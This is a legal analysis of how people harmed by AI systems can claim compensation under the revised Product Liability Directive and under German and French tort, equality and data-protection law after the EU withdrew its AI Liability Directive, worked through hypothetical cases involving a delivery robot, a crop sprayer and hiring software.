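# Compensation for AI harm under national tort law in the EU after the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

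## What the withdrawn directive offered and what product liability leaves out

Compensation for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in the European Union depends mostly on national law. Each of the 27 member states has its own tort law, which lets injured people claim damages from somebody even if they have no contract with them. The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sets duties for providers and deployers of AI systems but does not give injured people a right to claim damages. A provider develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made claims under national tort law easier to prove, but the Commission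 withdrew it in 2025. The EU therefore has no general liability regime specific to AI, as Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*.

### Fault, causation and proof

Suppose a courier firm runs delivery robots on city pavements. Under the manual, the robots must stay indoors when it snows. The firm sends them out in the snow anyway, and one fails to brake and breaks a pedestrian's wrist.

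In most countries, her basic claim is fault-based: she must show that the firm acted wrongfully, either on purpose or through lack of care. Ignoring the manual probably counts. She must also show causation, meaning that the robot hit her *because* the firm ignored the manual. She bears the burden of proof, so she loses if the judge cannot tell. The judge may well be unable to tell, since snow may have blinded the camera, or the software may have been likely to misread her dark coat even on a clear day, and she has never seen the logs and code that would show which.

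Product liability is strict, meaning that she would not need to show that anyone was careless. She would still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her.

### The two tools of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission wanted to address the kind of problem this pedestrian faces. In the recitals of its proposal (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), it argued that the opacity, autonomy and complexity of some AI systems can make it excessively difficult or impossible to prove that a particular input led to a particular output, and that people harmed by AI would then recover less than people harmed by other technology. It proposed two procedural tools to address this.

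Under Article 3, a court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. The AI Act imposes strict duties on such systems, which include those that screen job applicants. An injured person could request the order before suing if they had already asked the company and been refused, and had enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. Once they had sued, they first had to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. The court could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and had to take trade secrets into account. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court had to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant disproved it. Refusing the claimant's earlier private request did not trigger this presumption.

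Article 4 dealt with causation, and it did less than the phrase "presumption of causality" suggests. Two links connect the courier firm's carelessness to the broken wrist: the carelessness has to explain the robot's output (its failure to brake), and the output has to explain the injury. The presumption supplied only the link from fault to output, and only if all of these held:

- The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3, and the fault breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
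- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

Under the withdrawn directive, the pedestrian would have had a good case, because one of the Commission's examples is a system that causes damage outside the area where it should operate, after a breach of a duty to limit that area. A failure to register the system or file a document would not have counted, since missing paperwork is unlikely to change what a system does.

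The presumption of a causal link had further conditions. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system had to show that the provider had breached one of five AI Act requirements, which covered training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt corrective action. A claimant suing a deployer had only to show that the deployer had ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data. In high-risk cases, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link without it. For all other AI systems, it applied only where the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. It mostly did not apply to people using AI privately, and any defendant could rebut it, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

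The directive would have left everything else to national law, including the definitions of fault and causation, the kinds of damage courts compensate, the division of liability among several wrongdoers, the time limits for suing and the standard of proof. Member states could also have kept rules more favourable to claimants, so the same accident could have led to different outcomes in two countries. Frattone (2025) adds in *Anatomy of a Fall*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that vague thresholds such as "excessive difficulty" would also have worked against uniform results.

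Critics also objected to recital 15, which said the directive did not need to cover cases where an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then made the assessment and acted. The Commission reasoned that the damage in such cases can be traced to a human act in the ordinary way. Critics found this unrealistic, because people often rely on a machine's preliminary assessment without scrutinising it, and many harmful systems, in hiring or lending for example, formally only advise. Frattone shares the criticism but thought that courts could have fixed this. She draws on the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring to argue that harm is not "caused by a human assessment" when the AI system's output has substantially shaped that assessment. Her argument is reasonable, but courts might not have accepted it, because SCHUFA concerned data protection law and recital 15 refers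 to advice that the human "took into account", which describes much of the reliance she has in mind.

### The withdrawal

The proposal never came close to adoption. Work on it stopped until the AI Act was finished, and in July 2024 the Commission circulated a version that matched the Act's final wording, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025). Several governments had objected to the proposal. The Commission promised to assess whether to table another one or try a different approach. Parliament was split. Its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, while other members still wanted common rules.

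Commentaries give different dates for the directive's withdrawal because the Commission's February 2025 announcement only stated its intent. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and made it formal by publishing it in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025).

### Sorting the harm

A claimant must now first identify the type of harm, because the revised Product Liability Directive covers only a closed list. Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists the damage that qualifies. Recital 24, in the full text from the Council of the European Union, names several kinds of harm that do not trigger liability by themselves.

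| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data serve any professional purpose |
| Non-material damage, such as pain and suffering | Only if it results from harm in the rows above, and as far as national law compensates it |
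| Pure economic loss | Not by itself |
| Discrimination | Not by itself |
| Privacy violations, including data leaks | Not by itself |

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body, property or another protected right. If the robot was defective, the manufacturer must compensate the pedestrian for lost wages because they follow from a broken wrist. A client whose AI agent makes a ruinous trade may lose the same sum but cannot recover it under the Product Liability Directive, because the loss did not follow from such an injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves the client to bear an AI agent's losses. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injury to people, but not for money the agent loses.

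The Product Liability Directive covers products used at work, although some commentaries report that it excludes them. The exclusion applies to the damaged property, and only if that property is used exclusively for professional purposes. A warehouse worker can therefore claim for injuries from a defective industrial robot. A freelancer who uses one laptop for work and for films can claim for damage to the laptop but not to the client files on it, because any professional use of data excludes it from the directive. Companies cannot claim for their own losses because the directive protects only natural persons.

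The words "by themselves" in recital 24 leave a small opening, because someone who develops medically recognised depression after an AI system discriminates against them has suffered a harm on the list. They would still have to show that the system was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires, and it is far from obvious that a biased credit score is unsafe in that sense.

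Product liability falls on the manufacturer, which includes the provider of an AI system. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are also liable. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The deployer is normally not liable unless it built the system for its own use or substantially modified it. If the delivery robot had no defect and the courier firm ignored the manual, nobody owes the pedestrian anything under product liability. She would have to prove fault and causation under national law, where the AI Liability Directive would have helped her. For physical injury, this is probably the biggest loss from the withdrawal.

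A claimant is much better off suing a manufacturer. The revised directive contains its own versions of both withdrawn tools, and they apply to every product, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain disclosure from the defendant, and if the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

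### Undiscoverable defects and older products

A manufacturer can escape liability in several ways, for example by proving that the defect results from compliance with legal requirements. The most important defence for AI is in Article 11(1)(e), which requires the manufacturer to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. The test applies when the product reaches the market and for as long afterwards as the manufacturer controls it, which includes any period when the manufacturer can still supply software updates. So if researchers publish a failure mode a year after release, a company that still updates its model will struggle to use this defence for later accidents. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should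 remain liable for the harm it causes.

Member states can remove this defence. Article 18 lets them keep existing rules that exclude it, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, or introduce new ones for specific categories of product in the public interest. Frattone notes that where the defence succeeds, the claimant may still be able to claim under national tort law. That may not help much against the same manufacturer, though, because a company that could not have discovered a defect was hardly careless in missing it. The claimant would need to sue someone else or show that the manufacturer was at fault in some other way.

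The revised directive applies only to products that reach the EU market, or enter service, from 9 December 2026. Article 21 keeps the 1985 directive in force for earlier products, even if the accident happens after that date, presumably because manufacturers designed, priced and insured those products under the old rules. The 1985 directive lacks the disclosure right and the presumptions, and it does not list lost data as damage or name software as a product. Both directives generally cut off claims ten years after a product reaches the market, so a claim over a car sold in November 2026 could begin under the old rules as late as November 2036. It is harder to tell which directive applies to software, because the articles do not settle when a new version of an existing AI model counts as a new product.

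### Which states are ready

A directive needs transposition, the adoption of national law that puts it into effect. Germany has done this. The Bundestag adopted the law on 8 October 2026, the date announced for the vote in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria had only a ministerial draft in early December.

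France looks likely to miss the deadline. In January 2026 its justice ministry opened a consultation on a draft amending Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code, but there is no sign of an adopted law. Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, a report to the council of the Paris Bar, found that the draft did not expressly mention medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private data or the liability of software component makers. He warned that victims could lose compensation that the directive guarantees, particularly for data.

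If a state transposes the revised directive late, its old product liability statute stays in force and covers new products too. A claimant cannot invoke the directive directly against a private company, as follows from the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Faccini Dori* (1994). From the deadline, however, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. A French judge could probably read "product" to include software, but would find it much harder to ignore the €500 threshold for property damage, which a French decree states explicitly and the revised directive abolishes.

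A claimant suing a public body, such as a state hospital that built its own diagnostic system, can also rely directly on the directive's precise and unconditional provisions. Under the Court's *Francovich* judgment (1991), a person who loses compensation because the state failed to transpose a directive can sue the state for the lost amount. This requires a separate lawsuit, in which the claimant must prove that they would have received the money if the state had transposed the directive on time.

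## Proving fault and recovering financial loss in Germany and France

Suppose a farmer grows lentils on land he owns and has agreed to sell the harvest to a processor. His neighbour hires a contractor, who sends out an autonomous sprayer full of weedkiller. The sprayer crosses the boundary and ruins the farmer's crop, which was worth €40,000. The processor loses €15,000 in profit because it has no lentils to process.

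The revised Product Liability Directive helps neither of them, because the crop is professional property and the processor has suffered only financial loss. They have to rely on national law, and Germany and France treat them quite differently. (The farmer has no contract with the contractor. If he had one, French law would make him sue under it instead of in tort.)

### Which losses count

Under §823(1) of the German Civil Code, a person who intentionally or carelessly injures someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right" must pay for the resulting damage. This covers the farmer's loss because the crop is his property. It does not cover the processor's loss, because the processor had only a contractual claim to the lentils, which binds only the farmer, and §823(1) does not protect money as such.

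German courts have added a right to an established and operating business, but it protects only against interference directed at the business as such. Schoppmann (2024), in *Die KI-Haftungsrichtlinie und das deutsche Recht*, suggests that it could apply when an AI system halts a company's production, which might help the processor. However, in 1958 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, rejected a claim by a factory that lost production after a digger cut its power cable, and the sprayer had even less to do with the processor's business than the digger had with the factory's.

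Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, without listing protected interests, and Article 1241 adds that carelessness is enough. According to the Paris Court of Appeal's 2025 guidance for practitioners, *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA ?*, the type of interest harmed matters little as long as the loss is direct and certain. In 1970 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, let a factory recover its losses after a bulldozer broke the gas main that supplied it, which is nearly the opposite of the result in the German cable case.

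To prove its €15,000 in lost profit, the French processor would still need a firm contract with the farmer and evidence of what it would have earned. If it could easily have bought other lentils at the same price, the sprayer did not cause the loss. If the harvest might have failed anyway, the court would award only part of the sum, for the lost chance to earn it.

German lawyers usually defend the exclusion of pure economic loss by pointing out that such losses can spread widely. The processor's haulier and customers may also lose money over the same lentils, and one careless contractor could owe damages that seem out of proportion to the mistake. French judges limit liability by deciding which losses are direct enough to compensate. This approach compensates more people than the German rule, but its results are harder to predict.

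### Fault and the AI Act

In both countries, the farmer can show fault by comparing what the defendant did with what a careful business would have done. A careful contractor loads the right field map, checks the wind and keeps someone ready to stop the machine. A careful manufacturer designs the sprayer to stay inside its boundary, warns users about known weaknesses and watches for problems after the sale.

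The AI Act could make such duties more precise, since it requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and test for accuracy, and deployers to follow the instructions and supervise the system. In *Wilder Westen nach der Rücknahme der KI-Haftungsrichtlinie?*, a talk about delivery drones, the Cologne lawyers Meyer and Krumm (2025) use the Act this way and conclude that the AI Liability Directive's withdrawal leaves no liability gap. In France, the Paris guidance treats any breach of an AI Act duty as a possible fault. German courts can use the Act to define duties of care under §823(1), and Schoppmann notes that they could add precautions the Act does not mention. A company that complied with the Act could therefore still be negligent.

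But most of the useful duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, it set the date at 2 August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard as published. If a company sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, later units of that model are also exempt until its design changes significantly.

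The same regulation also removed machinery, probably including the sprayer, from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that machine manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

For now, the farmer has to rely on the sprayer's manual, existing rules on machinery and pesticides, and ordinary good practice. These may be enough if the contractor ignored a clear instruction. A judge could also treat the postponed duties as a sign of what careful companies already do, but the manufacturer would reply that lawmakers postponed them because nobody had settled the standards.

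### Rimkute's argument from effectiveness

Rimkute, in *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal*, argues that national courts will have to reach results close to those of the withdrawn directive anyway. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

- The AI Act in effect defines due care, so a court that awards damages for a breach is enforcing EU law.
- In *Crehan* and *Manfredi*, two competition cases, the EU Court of Justice held that people harmed by a breach of EU law must be able to claim compensation, even though the EU had not harmonised the liability rules.
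- Such claims fall under the principle of effectiveness, so national rules must not make compensation practically impossible or excessively difficult to obtain.
- In *Sanofi Pasteur*, a case about a hepatitis B vaccine, the Court held that a ban on circumstantial evidence would undermine EU product liability law. Courts may therefore have to infer fault or causation when direct evidence of what an AI system did is missing.

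She adds that national courts already have suitable tools. They can infer fault when an accident would not normally happen without it, or assume that evidence a party withholds would have hurt that party's case. These tools resemble the withdrawn directive's presumptions, so she considers the controversy over the directive overstated.

I think the weakest step is the move from competition law to the AI Act.

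*Crehan* and *Manfredi* concerned the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements, which the Court had long treated as a source of individual rights, whereas companies owe most of their AI Act duties to regulators. The Act lets people complain to an authority and, for some high-risk decisions, demand an explanation, but it does not mention damages. In 2022 the Court held that EU air-quality limits give individuals no right to damages from the state, even though the limits exist to protect health. But *Muñoz* (2002) supports Rimkute's position. The Court held there that a grape trader must be able to sue a competitor for breaking EU quality standards, because private lawsuits help to enforce them. The Court has not yet decided which line of cases applies to the AI Act.

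*Sanofi Pasteur* also provides too little support for Rimkute's argument. The Court allowed judges to rely on circumstantial evidence, but it rejected a rule under which a fixed set of facts would always establish causation. Neither Germany nor France bans circumstantial evidence, so the principle of effectiveness would mostly require their courts to do what they already do. The principle also cannot help a claimant who relies on a duty that does not start until December 2027. Rimkute may still be right about the results, but if so, it will be largely because national judges choose to help claimants.

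### Proving causation

The farmer can easily show that the sprayer ruined his crop. The residue on the plants matches the weedkiller in the tank, and the dead strips are as wide as the sprayer's boom. He will find it much harder to show why the sprayer crossed the boundary. The contractor may have loaded an old map, or the software may have misread a correct one.

A German judge must be convinced of the causal link, although absolute certainty is not necessary. If the facts fit a typical course of events, prima facie proof lets the judge infer the usual cause unless the defendant shows a serious possibility of a different one. This works well for a car that leaves an empty road, but less well for a new AI system, because there is little experience of how it typically fails.

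The lentil farmer's claim is easier to prove against the manufacturer. In 1968 the Bundesgerichtshof decided a case about a poultry farmer whose hens died after a vet gave them contaminated vaccine. It held that once the claimant proves that a product was defective when it left the manufacturer, and that the defect caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. The lentil farmer could use this rule, but he would still have to prove the defect and the causal link himself.

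Article 1382 of the Civil Code allows French judges to infer a fact from serious, precise and consistent indications. The Paris guidance suggests using this power to ease the proof problems that the withdrawn directive was meant to address. Rimkute describes a related French method, proof by exclusion. For example, if a patient catches an infection after a transfusion and no other cause is plausible, the clinic must prove that the blood was clean. An expert who ruled out the map, the wind and a lost satellite signal could similarly argue that the sprayer's software caused the harm.

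### Getting the logs

The sprayer's logs might settle the question, but the contractor or the manufacturer holds them. §142 of the German Code of Civil Procedure lets a court order a party or a third party to produce records that one of the parties has referred to. The farmer can use it only after he has sued, and he must identify the records and explain what they would show. Courts refuse requests made only to search for grounds for a claim. If the contractor disobeys an order, the court cannot force the contractor to hand over the logs, but it can take the refusal into account when weighing the evidence.

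German courts soften this by requiring a defendant to give a specific account of events that the claimant could not have observed. If the contractor only denies the farmer's version, the court can treat it as admitted. Before suing, the farmer can also ask the court to appoint an expert to examine the sprayer.

Article 145 of the French Code of Civil Procedure is considerably stronger than the German rules. Anyone with a legitimate reason to preserve or establish evidence can ask a judge to order investigative measures before a lawsuit begins. The judge can appoint an expert to examine the sprayer or send a judicial officer to copy its logs, if necessary without warning the other side. The request must be proportionate and limited to relevant material, but trade secrecy alone does not defeat it. The directive's withdrawal therefore makes little difference to French claimants gathering evidence,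 but a considerable one to German claimants.

### Liability without fault

The French farmer may not need to know why the sprayer crossed the boundary. Article 1242 makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping, and since the *Jand'heur* judgment of 1930 they cannot escape liability by proving they were careful. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing, here the contractor.

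In *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?*, Métais (2024) says that the thing must have been abnormal and have played an active role in the damage, and warns that abnormality is hard to prove for AI. This is less of a problem with the sprayer, because French courts presume an active role when a moving thing comes into contact with the damaged property. In its defence, the contractor would have to prove *force majeure*, an external event that it could neither foresee nor resist, or show that the farmer was partly to blame. A software error in its own machine would not count as external.

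The contractor might object that it does not control the software. French courts have occasionally split the keeping of a thing, making one person liable for its use and another for its internal structure, most famously after oxygen cylinders exploded in the 1950s. The Paris guidance suggests that this approach could divide liability between deployer and provider. Métais describes a version that divides liability between the hardware manufacturer and the software developer, and notes that it does not work for AI without a physical body.

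Whether software alone counts as a thing remains unsettled. Article 1242 does not require a thing to be tangible, and the guidance refers to AI systems in general. But a business that uses a forecasting tool on someone else's servers controls very little of it, and software does not physically touch anything, so the presumption based on contact would not help a claimant. A farmer who lost his crop because he followed an app's bad advice should probably argue fault as well.

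France also allows a strict liability claim against the manufacturer. Its current product liability law covers damage to professional property, which the EU directive excludes, and the EU Court accepted in 2009 that states may extend liability in this way. The farmer could therefore recover his loss above €500 if he proved a defect. This may change, since according to the Paris guidance only private individuals are expected to benefit from the new regime.

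Germany has no general equivalent of Article 1242. Its strict liability for motor vehicles usually does not cover a farm machine working in a field. §831 of the Civil Code presumes that an employer was at fault when a worker causes damage, unless the employer proves that it selected and supervised the worker carefully. Some scholars would apply this rule to AI agents by analogy, but Schoppmann rejects the idea because §823 already covers such cases. The farmer may have a claim against his neighbour instead. In 1984 the Bundesgerichtshof granted compensation without fault after rain washed weedkiller from one field onto another, and the same reasoning could apply here.

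Against the contractor and the manufacturer, the likely results are:

| Claim | Germany | France |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer against contractor, €40,000 | Recovers if he proves that carelessness caused the crossing | Recovers without proving fault |
| Farmer against manufacturer, €40,000 | Recovers if he proves a defect that caused the damage and the manufacturer cannot disprove fault | Recovers, less €500, if he proves a defect that caused the damage |
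| Processor against contractor, €15,000 | Recovers nothing for ordinary carelessness | Recovers without proving fault, if the loss is direct and certain |
| Processor against manufacturer, €15,000 | Recovers only through the exceptions below | Recovers if it proves fault and a direct and certain loss |

### The German exceptions for financial loss

The processor has two ways around §823(1). The first is §826, under which anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends public policy must compensate them, even if the harm is purely financial. Intent includes knowing that harm is likely and accepting it. If the manufacturer knew that its sprayers ignored boundaries and hid this to keep selling them, the processor might have a case. It would still have to prove that the manufacturer foresaw and accepted losses of this kind, and an outdated map is far from enough to prove that.

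Under §823(2), carelessness can be enough for liability if the defendant broke a protective statute, meaning a rule intended to protect particular people. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil vom 26. Juni 2023* (2023), a judgment about diesel cars, shows how an EU product rule can count as one. The claimant had bought a used car and alleged that its software illegally reduced emission controls. German courts had previously refused to let buyers return such cars under §823(2), because they did not think the emission rules protected a buyer's interest in avoiding an unwanted contract.

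In March 2023 the EU Court held that the approval rules also protect individual buyers. Each car comes with a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the car meets EU requirements, and the Court found that this creates a direct link between manufacturer and buyer. The Bundesgerichtshof then accepted the German rules on these certificates as protective statutes. It still refused to unwind the purchase for mere carelessness, but let buyers claim the amount they had overpaid, which it set at 5 to 15 per cent of the price. Once a buyer proves the breach, the manufacturer must disprove fault.

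Suppose a buyer paid €30,000 and the court sets the loss at 10 per cent, or €3,000, so the car was worth €27,000 at purchase. If the buyer has since had €12,000 of use from it and it is still worth €16,000, these benefits total €28,000. The €1,000 by which they exceed the car's original value is deducted from the €3,000, and the buyer receives €2,000. The OLG München's *Endurteil v. 22.12.2023* (2023) confirms that such benefits can reduce the claim to zero. The Bundesgerichtshof (2026) was still applying the 2023 principles in April.

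German courts could treat the AI Act as a protective statute, as in the diesel case, but the argument is weaker. Providers of high-risk systems will have to declare that their systems comply, but they keep this declaration mainly for the authorities, while a car buyer needs the certificate to register the car. The AI Act's duties are also vaguer. Schoppmann doubts whether "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" is precise enough for a protective statute, and the Bundesgerichtshof presumed fault in the diesel case only because the emissions ban was sufficiently specific. The closest parallel to the diesel buyers would be a business that overpaid for a non-compliant AI system.

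The AI Act's ban on certain manipulative systems may be a better candidate for protecting people's money. The ban already applies, and the Act's recitals list serious harm to financial interests among the dangers it addresses. It could help someone whom an AI system manipulated into a ruinous purchase, but not the processor, which bought no AI system and was not manipulated. The processor will have to bear the €15,000 loss itself unless the manufacturer acted intentionally or another protective statute covers its profits.

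## Claiming for discrimination, privacy violations and false statements

Suppose an accountant in Leipzig applies for a job that pays €4,000 a month. The employer's software gives her a low score, and the employer rejects her. Hackers then steal her application from the employer's database. A few months later, another employer reads a chatbot's false statement that she has a conviction for embezzlement.

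Discrimination, privacy violations and infringements of personality rights do not by themselves give a victim a product liability claim, although *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) calls them the risks most characteristic of AI. The victim needs a separate claim for each.

### Discrimination

EU equality law bans employers from discriminating on grounds of sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must prove that it did not discriminate. The applicant does not have to show that the discrimination was intentional.

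Suppose the software marks down people with career gaps. This criterion looks neutral, but it affects more women than men because women take more parental leave. Using it is indirect discrimination unless the employer shows that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The employer cannot use the software as an excuse. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch equality body, tells employers that they are responsible even when an algorithm discriminates by accident.

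The German statute, available in English as Gesetze im Internet's *General Act on Equal Treatment* (2006), is usually called the AGG. §22 contains the shifted burden of proof, and §15 gives the applicant two claims against the employer, though none against the company that made the software:

- She can recover financial loss, mainly lost wages, unless the employer shows that it was not responsible for the breach.
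- She can also claim "appropriate compensation" for non-material damage, and German courts do not require fault for this.

If the employer proves that it would not have hired her anyway, the compensation for non-material damage cannot exceed three months' salary, here €12,000. She would probably get less, because the Federal Labour Court has accepted one and a half months' salary, or €6,000, as appropriate in ordinary cases. If she would have got the job, the cap does not apply and she can also claim lost wages. Five months without work would come to €20,000, minus any earnings or benefits. German lawyers disagree about how many months of wages such a claim can cover. Even if she wins, she pays her own lawyer in the first round, because the labour courts do not order the loser to reimburse those fees.

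She must claim in writing within two months of receiving the rejection, so by 11 March 2027 if it reaches her on 11 January. Under § 61b of the Labour Courts Act (*Arbeitsgerichtsgesetz*), she must then sue for compensation within three months of making that written claim. The EU Court of Justice accepted the two-month limit in 2010, provided it does not start before the applicant knows about the discrimination. She may therefore still be in time if a newspaper reveals a year later that the software marked women down.

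The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would extend the two-month deadline to four months. It would also create a free conciliation service that could ask the employer for documents, but its proposals would not be binding. The bill was still in committee on 30 October 2026, when von Stosch (2026) judged in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz* that it only partly achieves its aims. The DGB, Germany's trade union confederation, considers four months too short and points out that many European countries allow several years. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the parliamentary group of one of the governing parties, complains that the bill does too little about discriminatory AI.

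§21 of the AGG covers discrimination by businesses such as landlords and insurers. It allows similar claims with the same two-month deadline but no cap. Protection is less complete for loans. The ban on ethnic discrimination covers services offered to the public, but the ban on discrimination on other grounds mostly covers standardised transactions, which may not include a loan that depends on an individual credit check.

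### Finding out how others were scored

The accountant will most likely fail at the first step, establishing facts that suggest discrimination. A low score and the fact that she is a woman are not enough. If the software recommended 60 of 200 men for interview (30 per cent) but only 24 of 200 women (12 per cent), the difference would probably shift the burden of proof. However, only the employer has these figures.

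EU equality law does not entitle a rejected job applicant to know whether the employer hired someone else, or on what criteria. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had rejected twice wanted this information. The EU Court held that she had no right to it, but that a refusal to disclose anything can count towards a presumption of discrimination. She still lost in the Federal Labour Court a year later. The Dutch College voor de Rechten van de Mens gives opacity more weight. It consistently treats a selection procedure that outsiders cannot understand or check as contributing to a presumption, although other supporting facts are usually needed.

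Claimants can also rely on data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, and Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies used to argue that Article 22 did not apply because a human took the final decision. In the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The same reasoning should apply to a recruiter who merely follows a software ranking, but not to one who really reviews each application.

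The Court explained what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see. In 2014, the Bundesgerichtshof had protected a credit agency's scoring formula as a trade secret (Frattone, Verfassungsblog). After *Dun & Bradstreet*, an agency may still be able to keep its formula secret, but it cannot use that secrecy as a reason to give no explanation at all.

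The accountant still would not learn how other applicants scored, but she could ask whether her score would have been higher without the gap in her career. If the answer is yes, she has identified the criterion and can use public statistics on parental leave to argue that it disadvantages women. The employer has a month to answer and can extend this by two more in complex cases, so she should probably send her written AGG claim before the answer arrives.

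Claimants can also gather evidence by testing. *20 Jahre Gleichbehandlungsgesetz* (Pforzheimer Zeitung, 2026) describes a woman with a Pakistani name who won damages after she could not get a viewing for a flat but received offers when she asked under German-sounding names. An applicant could similarly submit two versions of the same CV, but an employer may object to fake applications, and one pair of results is weak evidence about software that scores thousands of people.

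### The French rules

French law shifts the burden of proof in the same way, through Article L1134-1 of the Labour Code for employment and a 2008 statute for most other areas. Claimants have five years from discovering the discrimination to sue, and damages are not capped because the court must compensate the whole loss.

A rejected applicant usually claims for a lost chance. If the job would have left her €20,000 better off and she had a one in four chance of getting it, the court would award €5,000, plus something for the distress. Before suing, she can also ask a judge to order disclosure of evidence under Article 145 of the French Code of Civil Procedure. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld an order requiring an employer to hand over male colleagues' payslips to a woman who suspected unequal pay. A judge could order the disclosure of anonymised applicant scores on the same basis.

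### Meta's job advertisements

The campaign group Global Witness tested an algorithm from the outside on a larger scale by placing real job advertisements on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the audience was 90.9 per cent men for jobs such as mechanic and 78.6 per cent women for jobs such as preschool teacher. These results created a presumption of discrimination that Facebook's owner, Meta, could not rebut, and in February 2025 the Dutch equality body found indirect sex discrimination.

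France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Meta rejected the decision (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It had three months to outline corrective measures (Kumararajah, *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*).

Neither body can award damages, and nobody appears to have received any. To win damages from Meta, a woman would have to identify a particular job advertisement, which would be difficult, and then show that Meta's algorithm kept it from her, that she would have applied and that she had a real chance of getting the job.

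### Privacy violations

The accountant can claim for the stolen application under Article 82 of the GDPR, which requires an infringement of the regulation, damage and a causal link between the two. The defendant is normally the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Here, that is the employer. Unlike most tort claimants, the accountant does not have to prove fault, because the controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

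The claimant also gets help with proving the infringement. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU Court of Justice held that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate, although a successful attack does not in itself show that they were inadequate. This burden of proof helps claimants who have never seen the system.

The main difficulty is usually proving damage. In C-300/21 (2023), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings. A man who was offended that it had linked him to a particular party claimed €1,000. The Court held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. He therefore had to prove some harm, however slight. In later cases the Court accepted a well-founded fear of misuse as damage, but not a purely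 hypothetical risk.

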